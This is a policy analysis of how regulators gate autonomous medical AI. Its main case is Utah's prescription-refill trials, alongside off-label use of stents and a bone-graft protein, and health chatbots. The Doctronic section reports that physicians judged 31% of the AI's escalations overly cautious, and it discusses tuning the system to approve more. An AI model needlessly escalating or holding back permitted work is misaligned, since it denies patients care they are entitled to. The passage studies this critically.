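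According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health's psychiatric refill software passes the first phase only if a physician agrees with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. In the second phase, physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements.

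It makes sense for the standard to rise as supervision falls, because the first gate is easy to pass by luck. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass it about one time in eight. That software would average 30 disagreements at the second gate and have almost no chance of passing. But by then it would have sent up to 1,000 prescriptions without anyone checking them first.

Nolla Health's acne trial has a lower agreement threshold, 95%, and also requires that the software miss no hard stops. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Once the software has met both requirements "across hundreds of cases", the company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact. Bruce reported smaller steps, with physicians approving prescriptions for the first 100 patients and reviewing them afterwards for the next 400.

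| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Refills of about 190 drugs | Psychiatric refills | Diagnosing and treating acne |
| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Result needed | No number in the agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
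| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event |

Nolla's lower threshold is defensible because doctors have more legitimate ways to disagree about a new treatment than about continuing an old one, and a poor choice of acne cream usually does little damage. A serious adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours, also immediately returns the programme to full physician review.

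Utah has also approved August AI, which runs a third refill trial, and Expect Fitness, which offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. When the state prepared *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate, so the standards it sets for the first few companies may affect many others.

### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic had little evidence about refills when it started. Its proposal relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug they already use. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah should have required data on refills before the launch.

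Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, made a similar criticism in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She thought the programme had meaningful safeguards and deserved a fair hearing. But she objected that the programme had little evidence of how well the system worked, and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings.

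Utah has since answered part of this. In May it published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both describe:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician.
- When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
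- A second physician looked at that 9%. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all the cases the AI had recommended.
- Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither account gives the number of cases, so outsiders can't tell what rate of harm the results rule out. The state should have that number, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how many of each a physician reviewed.

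The missing case count matters less for a comparison with Legion's gate, which allows four disagreements in 250 cases, or 98.4% agreement. At 91% agreement, Doctronic would have about 22. It would fall short whether the 91% came from 100 cases or 1,000, since the plausible range is roughly 84–95% with 100 cases and 89–93% with 1,000. If the gate also counted escalations, Doctronic's agreement rate would drop to about 85%.

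The 97% figure would narrowly miss Legion's first threshold of 98% but pass Nolla's. With only 100 cases, chance could easily explain the shortfall. So Doctronic's results could pass or fail depending on whose threshold applied and which of the two rates the regulator used.

The 91% is the better figure for a gate because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the rate but not lower it. A fair check would also have a second physician review some of the renewals the first had approved.

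The escalation figures are reassuring because they suggest that the software generally errs towards escalation, as a new system should. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a patient's time, while a wrong renewal may injure them. If a gate combined both kinds of mistake in a single agreement rate, companies would have an incentive to escalate less.

The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which would answer one of Mello's objections if officials publish it in enough detail. The state's slides also list Mello as a member of the group that advises the state on healthcare AI.

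Doctronic's twelve months ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to twelve months, although the Utah Office of AI Policy says it may grant two. In late October, the office's website still described any continuation as a decision it had to make, and no extension appears to have been publicly announced since. Doctronic was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, so the evidence published so far comes from a period when a doctor checked each of the software's decisions.

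### Why agreement is not safety

A high agreement rate may only mean that most requests are easy. Physicians would apparently have renewed about 74% of all requests to Doctronic, including those they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. In a more stable group of patients, where physicians would renew 99% of requests, the same program would have about an 89% chance of passing Legion's first gate. Regulators should publish the agreement rate that approving everything would achieve next to the AI's own rate.

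They also need to know how often doctors agree with each other. According to the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed among themselves. The published percentages fit this claim. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. If second physicians wanted more information as often as first physicians did across all renewals, at least one of the two would want it in about 15% of renewals and both would want it in 3%. Two doctors would therefore agree about 88% of the time.

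If doctors agree that rarely, a human doctor would usually miss a 98% threshold too. Legion's reviewers may agree more often, since its list of drugs is much narrower. But a company that faces an unreachable threshold has an incentive to find more lenient reviewers, or to count a case as agreement if any reviewer approves it. Utah could avoid this by mixing AI renewals with ordinary renewals by doctors and asking independent physicians to judge them without knowing which was which. A score of 91% for the AI would be respectable if the doctors' renewals also scored 91%.

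This comparison would also test one of the state's better arguments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its memorandum that ordinary renewals are often cursory, with a covering clinician working through a queue of requests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorisation. It would be unfair to demand perfection from software while accepting these practices from people, but we can't know whether the software is better or worse than ordinary renewal until someone measures both in the same way.

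Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong if they lack the same fact. In the trial, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient has developed kidney disease since the last prescription and doesn't mention it, pharmacy records will show which drugs the patient collected but not the diagnosis. The AI then recommends renewal, the physician approves, and the case counts as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists new kidney disease among the facts that a patient may not volunteer but a full medical record may reveal. The office still chose to encourage rather than require patients to share their records, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help.

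Agreement rates also don't measure how serious a mistake is. Nine disagreements in 1,000 could be about paperwork or missed bleeding ulcers. Doctronic has rated the severity of its disagreements, and the cases it reported in the first months ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Independent reviewers should rate severity too, and a gate could allow several minor disagreements but no severe ones.

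The office also said, after about three months, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians were authorising every renewal at the time and could prevent an incident by catching a dangerous renewal, so the clean record is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Officials will get their first direct evidence about harm from the AI alone in phase two.

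Harm may also appear too late to inform the decision to move to the next phase. The software can renew a drug for up to 90 days, and damage to the kidneys or bones may take longer to show. Doctronic must report harmful outcomes it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never think to tell the company. The state planned to leave most measures of outcome and benefit to later phases. It would learn more by contacting every patient after three and six months, or by matching renewals against hospital records.

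Checking renewals for errors would miss some harm. Mello notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The software might correctly renew a blood-pressure pill for a woman who would otherwise have gone to her doctor and learned that she had diabetes. To find out how often this happens, the state would need to compare similar patients who did and didn't use the software, but the trial has no comparison group. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), written after the state's medical board asked officials to suspend the programme, calls each agreement a "controlled test". The trial is controlled in the sense that officials supervise it.

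### Looking for rare errors on purpose

Regulators can learn about rare dangers without waiting for 30,000 ordinary cases. The rate of harmful renewals is roughly the share of patients for whom a renewal would be dangerous, multiplied by the chance that the software misses the danger. Regulators can test directly how often the software misses such dangers.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a new condition that makes the drug unsafe. Testers could write 300 realistic cases of this kind and give them to the software. If it caught all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%, and the rate of dangerous renewals below 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 ordinary patients to get the same assurance.

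This method could improve Nolla's rule about missed hard stops. If 300 people use the acne software and 2% of them have a condition that should make it stop, only six patients will test whether it does. Stopping for all six is compatible with missing as many as 39% of such patients. The gate would be much stronger if it required a minimum number of hard-stop cases, counting planted ones.

Utah already does some testing of this kind. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's software found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the software's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely. The state says independent auditors and academic organisations will stress-test the guardrails in trials like Nolla's.

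Planted cases cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and an invented patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a real one. Good results on these cases can justify a cautious start, but regulators still need to follow real patients.

A regulator could also use the rule of three to decide how many patients to expose next, provided somebody checks what happened to every patient. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the highest plausible rate of such harm is 0.24%. If the next stage admits 5,000 people, the software should seriously harm no more than about 12 of them. If it harms none, the total reaches 6,250 patients, and a further stage of 25,000 would have the same plausible maximum of 12. If that stage also passes without serious harm, the regulator could rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000.

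Doctronic's agreement has no such limit. After 1,250 patients, the software may renew prescriptions for any number of eligible Utah residents while physicians check 5–10% of its work. If they check 5%, any given dangerous renewal has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

The strongest argument against stricter requirements for advancing to the next stage is that delay could harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, and Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. If the software prevented even a small share of those deaths, a long trial could do more harm than a brief one. But patients in the first phase already get renewals online, with a doctor's approval. Delay therefore mostly postpones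 the savings from removing the doctor, and it leads to deaths only if there are too few doctors to approve the renewals in time.

### When the software changes

Evidence about medical software can become outdated because a company can change the software every week, whereas a drug stays the same. Doctronic's agreement includes plans for "continuous improvement", including the use of clinical outcomes in training and regular updates to its safety settings. According to TechTarget, Mello warns that companies may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start.

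Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications now that physicians have called some of its escalations overly cautious. If the company could get the AI to approve exactly those requests as well, about 9% of the total, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81% and nobody would be worse off. But physicians agreed with more than twice as many escalations, about 19% of all requests, and with a looser setting the AI would probably approve some of those too.

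The 91% agreement rate would then describe a version of the software that no longer existed. It would also leave out the most important cases, those the new version would be approving for the first time, because physicians had judged them as escalations. According to Utah's data sheet, less overcaution would improve access, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

Restarting the count after every small update would be wasteful and would discourage the company from fixing mistakes. A better rule would require the company to run each new version on all the earlier cases and send every changed decision to an independent physician. If 1,250 old cases produced 12 changed decisions, a physician could review those 12 in an afternoon. If an update released a new kind of case, at least those cases should go back to review before sending.

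Old cases are of limited use for testing a new version, because the software now asks patients its own questions. A new version might ask different ones, and nobody knows how past patients would have answered. If the interview changed, the company would need to test it on new patients or convincing simulated ones, and the earlier agreement rate would be weak evidence that the new version was safe.

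## Keeping use inside the limit

Even if a company leaves its software unchanged, its trial evidence may not apply if doctors start using the software on patients unlike those in the trials. Staged approval depends on this being rare while researchers study the next group. Experience with earlier medical products gives little support for that assumption. Within a few years of approval, doctors were using some of them outside the approved limits more often than within them.

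### What the law leaves to doctors

The FDA could not have punished a gastroenterologist for using SEDASYS on a patient with severe heart disease. The U.S. Code leaves that decision to practitioners, so the agency has to work mainly through the company. It can set conditions on the sale of a device. For SEDASYS, it expected Ethicon to write the rule about on-site anaesthesia staff into its sales contracts. It can also act against a company that promotes an unapproved use.

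A case about electric shocks tested how far the doctors' protection goes. Some devices deliver shocks to stop people from hurting themselves or attacking others. The FDA banned the devices for those purposes only, after finding that they posed an unreasonable and substantial risk. A centre that treats such patients challenged the ban, along with parents and guardians. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour by two votes to one. It held that banning a device for one purpose regulates the practice of medicine, which the FDA may not do. Congress changed the law at the end of 2022 to allow such bans, but the FDA still needs strong evidence of danger, which it will rarely have for a use that nobody has studied.

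It is less clear how the protection applies to autonomous systems. The statute covers a practitioner who uses a device "within a legitimate health care practitioner-patient relationship". A radiologist who runs one patient's scan through software approved for a different kind of scan is plainly exercising medical judgement. But if a hospital's IT department sends every scan to that software and the reports go out unread, it would be hard to name the practitioner who chose the software for any particular patient. A court might decide that the protection doesn't cover this use, which would give regulators more power over autonomous systems than over assistive ones.

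### What companies may tell doctors

A company's statements about its product help determine the product's intended use. If the company promotes a device for patients outside its indications, the FDA can conclude that the company is selling the device for an unapproved use.

Doctors who use a product off-label still need to know how it performs in those patients, and the company often knows most about it. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes what a company may send them, including journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks, material from online reference services, and the company's own presentations of those publications. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company should disclose what doctors need to judge the studies' weaknesses. If the company follows this advice, the FDA does not intend to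 treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use.

Under the guidance, sound evidence about a device can come from randomised trials, well-documented case histories from qualified experts, or reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. A company whose software reads adults' chest X-rays could therefore probably send children's hospitals a careful report of how one hospital had used it on children.

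Under a 2021 rule, the FDA also doesn't infer that a company intends an unapproved use just because the company knows doctors use its product that way. Together, the two policies mean that a company can know most of its sales are off-label and send doctors favourable studies of those uses, and the FDA won't treat those two facts alone as evidence of intent.

The guidance isn't binding. The FDA also marked it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office had ruled on the paperwork involved, and the notice was still in place in March 2026.

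The agency gives two reasons for restricting promotion that are directly relevant to staged approval. First, evidence that a product works for one use does not guarantee that it works for another. Second, the restrictions encourage companies to run good studies, since a company that could advertise a narrowly approved product to everyone would gain less from paying for the next trial.

### Stents

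A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a clogged artery open. Drug-eluting stents also release a drug to slow the growth of tissue that could block the artery again. The trials that led to their approval excluded patients at high risk of heart problems.

Doctors went beyond the approved uses of drug-eluting stents almost immediately. In the first nine months after one brand, Cypher, was approved, more than a third of the drug-eluting stents placed were for off-label uses, according to The Hospitalist's *Drug‐Eluting Stents Frequently Used Off Label*. Science News' *Stents Stumble* describes doctors placing two stents end to end in long blockages and using stents where arteries fork and in the large artery that supplies most of the heart's blood.

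Win, Caldera and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical outcomes and stent thrombosis following off-label use of drug-eluting stents*, followed 3,323 patients who received drug-eluting stents at 42 US hospitals between July 2004 and September 2005. The study excluded people having the most severe type of heart attack. Of the patients included, 54.7% had at least one of nine characteristics that put them outside the approved indications.

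| | Off-label | On-label |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,817 | 1,506 |
| Died, had a heart attack or needed a repeat procedure before leaving hospital | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| Same outcomes within a year | 17.5% | 8.9% |
| Clot in the stent within a year | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The off-label patients made up 309 of the 440 people (70%) who had a bad outcome in the first year. Their risk was still about twice that of the other patients after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

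A second registry, published at the same time, had less alarming results. According to Patient Care's *Registries Confirm Worse Outcome When Drug-Eluting Stents Are Used Off-Label*, off-label patients had about twice the risk of death, heart attack or a clot in the first 30 days. But at one year, event rates were low in every group, at 4.4% for standard use, 7.6% for off-label use and 6.7% for untested uses. When the researchers left out early events and adjusted for how ill the patients were, they found no clear difference in deaths, heart attacks and clots.

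Neither registry could show whether the off-label patients should have had a different treatment. Sicker patients usually do worse whatever their treatment, so the useful comparison is between similar patients who were treated differently. The Gray Sheet's *Looking Off-Label* summarises two such comparisons, both published in January 2008. In off-label patients, drug-eluting stents did better than plain metal ones but worse than open-heart surgery.

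The first comparison, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is the best evidence in favour of off-label stenting. Patients given drug-eluting stents needed fewer repeat procedures than those given plain stents, and had about the same rates of death and heart attack. Doctors' freedom to ignore the label therefore probably helped patients who would otherwise have received a plain stent, but it may have harmed those who would otherwise have had bypass surgery. Mack, a surgeon, complained to Science News that off-label stenting had increasingly replaced bypass operations "without good evidence". Doctors chose the treatments in both comparisons, so differences between the patients may explain part of the results.

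Doctors in other countries also go beyond the label. A German and Austrian registry included 3,082 patients who received Absorb, a later type of stent that dissolves in the body, between 2013 and 2016. *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions* reports that 75.2% of them received it off-label. Clots formed within 30 days in 1.08% of the off-label patients (about 25 people) and 0.26% of the others (about two).

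### A bone-graft protein

In 2002 the FDA approved a product containing rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, for one operation. In that operation, surgeons reach the lower spine from the front and fuse a single joint, using a particular titanium cage. The protein meant surgeons didn't have to take bone from the patient's hip, which would have left a second wound.

*A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* (von Benecke, Tarsitano and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons were using the protein in 29% of all spinal fusions by 2010. It also reports that at least 85% of the protein's use between 2002 and 2007 was off-label, mostly in operations that reached the spine from the back. The true share may be higher, because nobody knows how many of the remaining patients received the approved cage. Some of the review's authors work for Locate Bio, a bone-graft company.

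About one use in seven was in the neck, where swelling can close the airway. In July 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications there, but the share of front-of-neck fusions using the protein rose to a peak of 11.1% in 2009 and did not fall to 4.1% until 2015. Surgeons did respond to the warning, but it changed practice far more slowly than the original approval had.

Doctors had also been relying on a misleading record. *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011) discusses a review of 13 industry-sponsored trials, which covered 780 patients and reported no complications from the protein. If the trials had reported complications honestly, the rule of three would put the complication rate below about one in 260. Yet FDA databases and studies without company funding described bone loss and dangerous swelling. Aspenberg, an orthopaedic surgeon,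 concluded that several of the sponsored papers were "deliberately deceitful". A US Senate inquiry found that the manufacturer, Medtronic, had been heavily involved in drafting and editing papers by doctors it paid as consultants.

The protein proved better than its 2011 reputation. Two independent reviews of the data found that after two years it worked about as well as bone from the hip. They also confirmed a higher complication rate in neck operations and more unwanted bone growth in one kind of operation done through the back. Use of the protein recovered, and by 2022 it was used in 20% of US spinal fusions.

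Surgeons also learned from their off-label patients. In *Changes in Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein-2 Use in Posterior Fusion*, Nabizadeh, Glassman and colleagues (2021) compared doses at their own institution in 2002–2004 and 2017–2019. In one type of off-label operation, the average dose fell by about half, from 12.0 to 6.2 milligrams, which they attribute to reports of complications. In another, it barely changed. The study did not follow patients' recovery, so it can't show that the lower dose worked as well. If it did, patients who had the first type of operation in the early years received about twice as much of the protein as they needed.

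### Does off-label use justify itself?

Defenders of off-label use argue that it reaches patients whom trials and companies neglect, and that doctors learn from it. The FDA partly agrees, noting in its guidance that off-label use may be most common in patients who have no proven treatment or have tried everything approved for their disease.

The best general evidence on the risks is about drugs. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions. Doctors recorded the reason for each prescription, so the researchers could tell which uses were off-label.

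| Use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk relative to on-label use, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the summary of results | 1.10 (plausible range 0.88–1.38) |

The extra risk to any one patient is modest, at about one additional adverse event for every 116 years that patients spend on off-label drugs, unadjusted for other differences between patients. The drugs may not cause all of it. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, Dreischulte points out that off-label patients are likely to be more vulnerable already, which may be why the trials excluded them.

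The last row suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether a regulator has approved it. That helps the defence, but according to the HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

Heart valves are a harder case because the patients had fewer alternatives. Doctors can replace a valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest, and they have used valves approved for other conditions in people whose aortic valve leaks. *Comparative outcomes of on-label and off-label transcatheter aortic valve replacement* combined studies of these patients. About 7% died within 30 days with an off-label valve, compared with 3% with a valve approved for the condition. The two groups came largely from different studies, so the patients may have differed too. Off-label treatment may well have helped people too frail for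 surgery, but they probably needed a valve made for their disease.

The claim about knowledge is true only where somebody kept records. Cardiologists learned about off-label stents because registries enrolled consecutive patients and followed them for a year. The early literature on rhBMP-2 left out the complications, and the FDA issued its warning six years after approval. AI could do better, since software can log every case it handles at almost no cost, but a log of its decisions doesn't include what happened to the patients afterwards.

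Off-label use of an autonomous system is harder to defend than off-label use of a drug or stent. The usual justification is that a doctor has looked at the patient and judged that the benefit outweighs the risk, which doesn't happen when nobody reviews the case. A change of settings could also extend the software to a new group of patients in hundreds of hospitals overnight, whereas surgeons took up rhBMP-2 one at a time and some noticed problems early.

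### When the label itself drifts

Label creep occurs when a regulator formally allows wider use without a new trial to support it, whereas off-label use leaves the label unchanged. Label creep can happen without any doctor breaking or bending a rule.

The 510(k) route allows label creep because each device has to match only its predicate, not the first device in the chain. Suppose the first device finds 95% of cases of a disease, and the FDA accepts any successor that comes within three percentage points of its predicate (an invented margin). The second device could find 92%, the third 89% and the fifth 83%. The FDA would probably refuse the fifth if its maker compared it with the first, but nobody has to make that comparison.

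The devices' purpose can drift in the same way. One program measures a lump that a radiologist has already found, the next points out possible lumps, and a third moves scans with possible lumps to the top of the queue. Each resembles the one before, but a mistake by the third can delay diagnosis for a patient whose scan nobody has looked at yet.

A 2023 study by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined such chains of predicates for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had a direct predicate with no AI in it. In radiology, the task often changed along the chain. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, although they found few recalls that might have involved the AI. A long or varied chain is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't prove that a device is unsafe.

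The problem could grow with the number of devices. Sandalow and colleagues report that the FDA listed more than 1,250 AI devices in July 2025, about 300 more than eleven months earlier. They add that the FDA requires continued monitoring less often for 510(k) devices than for devices from the other two routes. About 6% of AI devices have been recalled, often in their first year, and most of the recalled devices had gone on sale without much clinical testing.

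The FDA could slow the drift by asking each company to compare its device with the most recent one in the chain that was tested on patients. It can also set requirements for a whole type of device when it admits the first one. After admitting IDx-DR, for example, it required makers of similar retinal software to supply clinical data supporting their own indications, even if they use IDx-DR as their predicate.

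### Ways to enforce a limit

Regulators, companies and hospitals have several ways to keep a product within its indications, and people can get round all of them.

| Method | What it can stop | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | Advertising for other patients; use by cautious doctors | Doctors may lawfully ignore it, or put a borderline patient in a healthier class |
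| Required training | Use by staff who don't know the limit | Trained staff can still decide to exceed it |
| Sales contract | Sales to sites without the required staff or equipment | The seller loses income by enforcing it, and seldom sees individual patients |
| Software that refuses | Patients whose data show that they are ineligible | Staff or patients enter a different answer |
| Payment rules | Routine use that a hospital can't afford without insurance payments | Hospitals choose a different billing code, or patients pay for themselves |
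| Audit | Repeated misuse that appears in the records | Staff record the patient as eligible; the harm may come before the audit |

Labels and training work best on people who want to comply, and even Virginia Mason's careful staff used SEDASYS on a few class III patients. Those decisions may have been right, but a regulator that wants to know how a device performs within its limits can't leave every exception to its users.

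A software refusal is the strongest of these methods if the software can verify the fact that the refusal depends on. It can check an age against a medical record or recognise that a scan shows a knee and not a chest, but it can't verify that a patient has no chest pain. Most of FocalPoint's misses in the British trial were on slides from outside routine screening, and a simple check might have prevented them. The machine could not tell where a slide came from, but the laboratory could have put a code on routine screening slides and set the machine to reject any slide without it.

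Some refusals will be wrong, so clinicians may need a way to override them. Requiring clinicians to give their name and a reason would preserve medical judgement while creating a record of each exception. Hospitals would have to watch for staff who pick the first reason on the list every time. An override should probably not let an autonomous system act alone. The system could instead show the clinician its recommendation and leave the decision to them.

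Payment rules can influence doctors whom the FDA cannot regulate. From 2012, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for heart valves inserted through a blood vessel only if hospitals met certain conditions, such as entering patients in a national registry. These conditions restrained use and produced evidence. This approach works less well for cheap software, because a hospital may save enough on staff to use the software without insurer payment.

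Audits of eligibility need far fewer cases than studies of harm. If 5% of a system's patients fall outside its limit, a random check of 59 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 1.4%, the share that Virginia Mason reported for colonoscopy, the same chance would require 213 records. Four records would have been enough for the stents, which more than half of patients received off-label.

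An audit helps only if somebody can act on the result. Regulators could easily have discovered off-label stenting, and everyone in the field knew about it, but no authority was both able and willing to stop it.

Utah has more power to enforce limits on its AI trials than the FDA has over doctors. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, state law requires the office to audit participating companies, and the office can end an agreement based on what it finds. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must insure itself against claims or set aside money to pay them. The physician and the insurer therefore have their own reasons to make sure the software stays within its drug list and obeys its hard stops. These arrangements may be harder to maintain as the number of trials grows, because a small office has to examine every monthly report.

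European law will place part of the duty on hospitals. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices, must take measures to follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the systems. The 2024 Act set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices, but the European Commission later proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The duty on hospitals addresses part of a gap left by American law, which requires the company, but not the doctor, to respect the indications. Its effect will depend largely on how precisely companies write their instructions, since a hospital can comply with vague ones while using the software on almost anyone.

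### Chatbots with no indications at all

General-purpose chatbots are the extreme case because people use them for medical advice, but no regulator has specified which patients or conditions they are for. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. No one screens these people, and they have the company's terms of use instead of a label. OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, but a person who asks about symptoms at midnight is unlikely to have one available.

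A chatbot can't prescribe, but its advice can cause harm without a clinician ever reviewing the case, for example if it tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion and he stays at home. That is autonomous use by any strict definition, even if the company never intended it. Nobody knows how often such advice leads to serious harm, but if each of the 230 million people asked one question a week and one answer in 10,000 did, 23,000 people would be seriously harmed each week. That is many more than a trial the size of Doctronic's could injure in a year.

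The comparison also needs to include the people a chatbot helps. Some would otherwise have searched the web, waited weeks for an appointment or done nothing, and a chatbot may persuade some with dangerous symptoms to go to hospital. A strict ban on medical answers would remove these benefits, and people could probably get round it by saying they were writing a novel or asking for a friend.

Under American law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so a company can often avoid FDA regulation by not making medical claims. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers deliberately present their products as general wellness tools, and that consumers may not realise the FDA hasn't reviewed them. When OpenAI introduced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

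Such a statement probably should not settle the question when the company knows how people use the product. The FDA's 2021 rule protects companies that know about unapproved uses of an *approved* product, in order to preserve doctors' freedom to practise. A chatbot has no approved use, and often no doctor is involved, so the FDA could give more weight to actual use without interfering with medical practice. So far it has shown little interest in treating general-purpose chatbots as unapproved devices.

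The agency has at least asked for advice on the products that do make medical claims. In November 2024 its digital health advisers recommended that companies disclose the intended use, training data and estimated error rates of generative AI devices. Some compared evaluating these devices to assessing doctors, with standard tests followed by supervised practice. The advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. But a company that follows their recommendations takes on costs that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot avoids by disclaiming any medical purpose.

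This difference weakens the protection of a narrow limit. If Utah's acne software turns away a pregnant woman and she doesn't want to wait for a physician's call, she can ask a chatbot which of the creams she has at home will clear her skin. A good chatbot would ask whether she was pregnant, but no regulator has required it to, and no one will audit its advice. Regulators who tighten the limits on supervised systems should check where excluded patients turn instead, for example by asking them a month later what advice they followed.

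## Winning clinicians' acceptance

Most limits on medical AI depend on clinicians, who decide which patients are eligible, check the software's early decisions and treat the patients it hands over. They can also stop a product by refusing to use it or by persuading officials to withdraw it. In April 2026, three and a half months after Utah announced Doctronic's refill trial, most members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend it.

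Clinicians object to autonomous systems for several reasons. They may think patients will get hurt, or fear a lawsuit over a machine's mistake. They may expect to lose income or a part of the job they value. Some resent that nobody consulted them, and others accept the limit to low-risk patients but doubt it will last. These objections need different remedies. Insurance may reassure a doctor who fears a lawsuit when better evidence won't, but it won't make a dangerous machine safe.

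### What opposition is worth as evidence

Opposition from people who stand to lose money is weaker evidence against a system, but it is still evidence. Suppose half of all new systems are unsound, and a profession opposes 90% of the unsound ones. If it also opposes 60% of the sound ones because they threaten its income, its opposition raises the chance that a system is unsound only from 50% to 60%. If it has no income at stake and opposes just 20% of the sound ones, its opposition raises the chance to 82%.

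That calculation applies to opposition without specific reasons. A specific complaint can be checked regardless of who makes it. Anaesthesiologists had income at stake when they opposed SEDASYS, but they also said the machine could not prevent loss of consciousness, and the trial supported that claim.

It helps to ask objectors what result would change their minds. Some doctors may name a standard, such as fewer than one missed danger in 10,000 refills, and that is a proposal for an evidence gate. If a doctor says no result would be enough, the objection is about what medicine should be, which a trial can't settle.

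### The dispute in Utah

Utah's AI office can't approve a medical trial unless the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, also signs. The Medical Licensing Board advises that division, but neither agency consulted the board before Doctronic's launch. Speaking only for himself, board chair Alan Smith, a family physician, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. He felt officials had told them "no, you don't have a say in it".

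Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, discussed the trial with the board in March. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day list six of the 14 members as present, and only four of those six later signed the letter asking for suspension. The minutes also record a motion by a fifth signer, although they list him as absent. So more than half of the signers may never have heard Boyd explain the trial in person.

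The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its letter on 20 April. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed it, but one physician and both members of the public did not. The signatories argued that every refill requires a new check of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety. They recommended suspending the programme immediately "pending further discussion" and offered to help find safe uses of AI. They did not mention that physicians were reviewing every renewal.

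Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, refused the next day. They gave their reasons in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A physician approved each renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so in their view the programme already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. The two officials denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained that its members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting, against the intent of the open-meetings law. But they invited the board to examine the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

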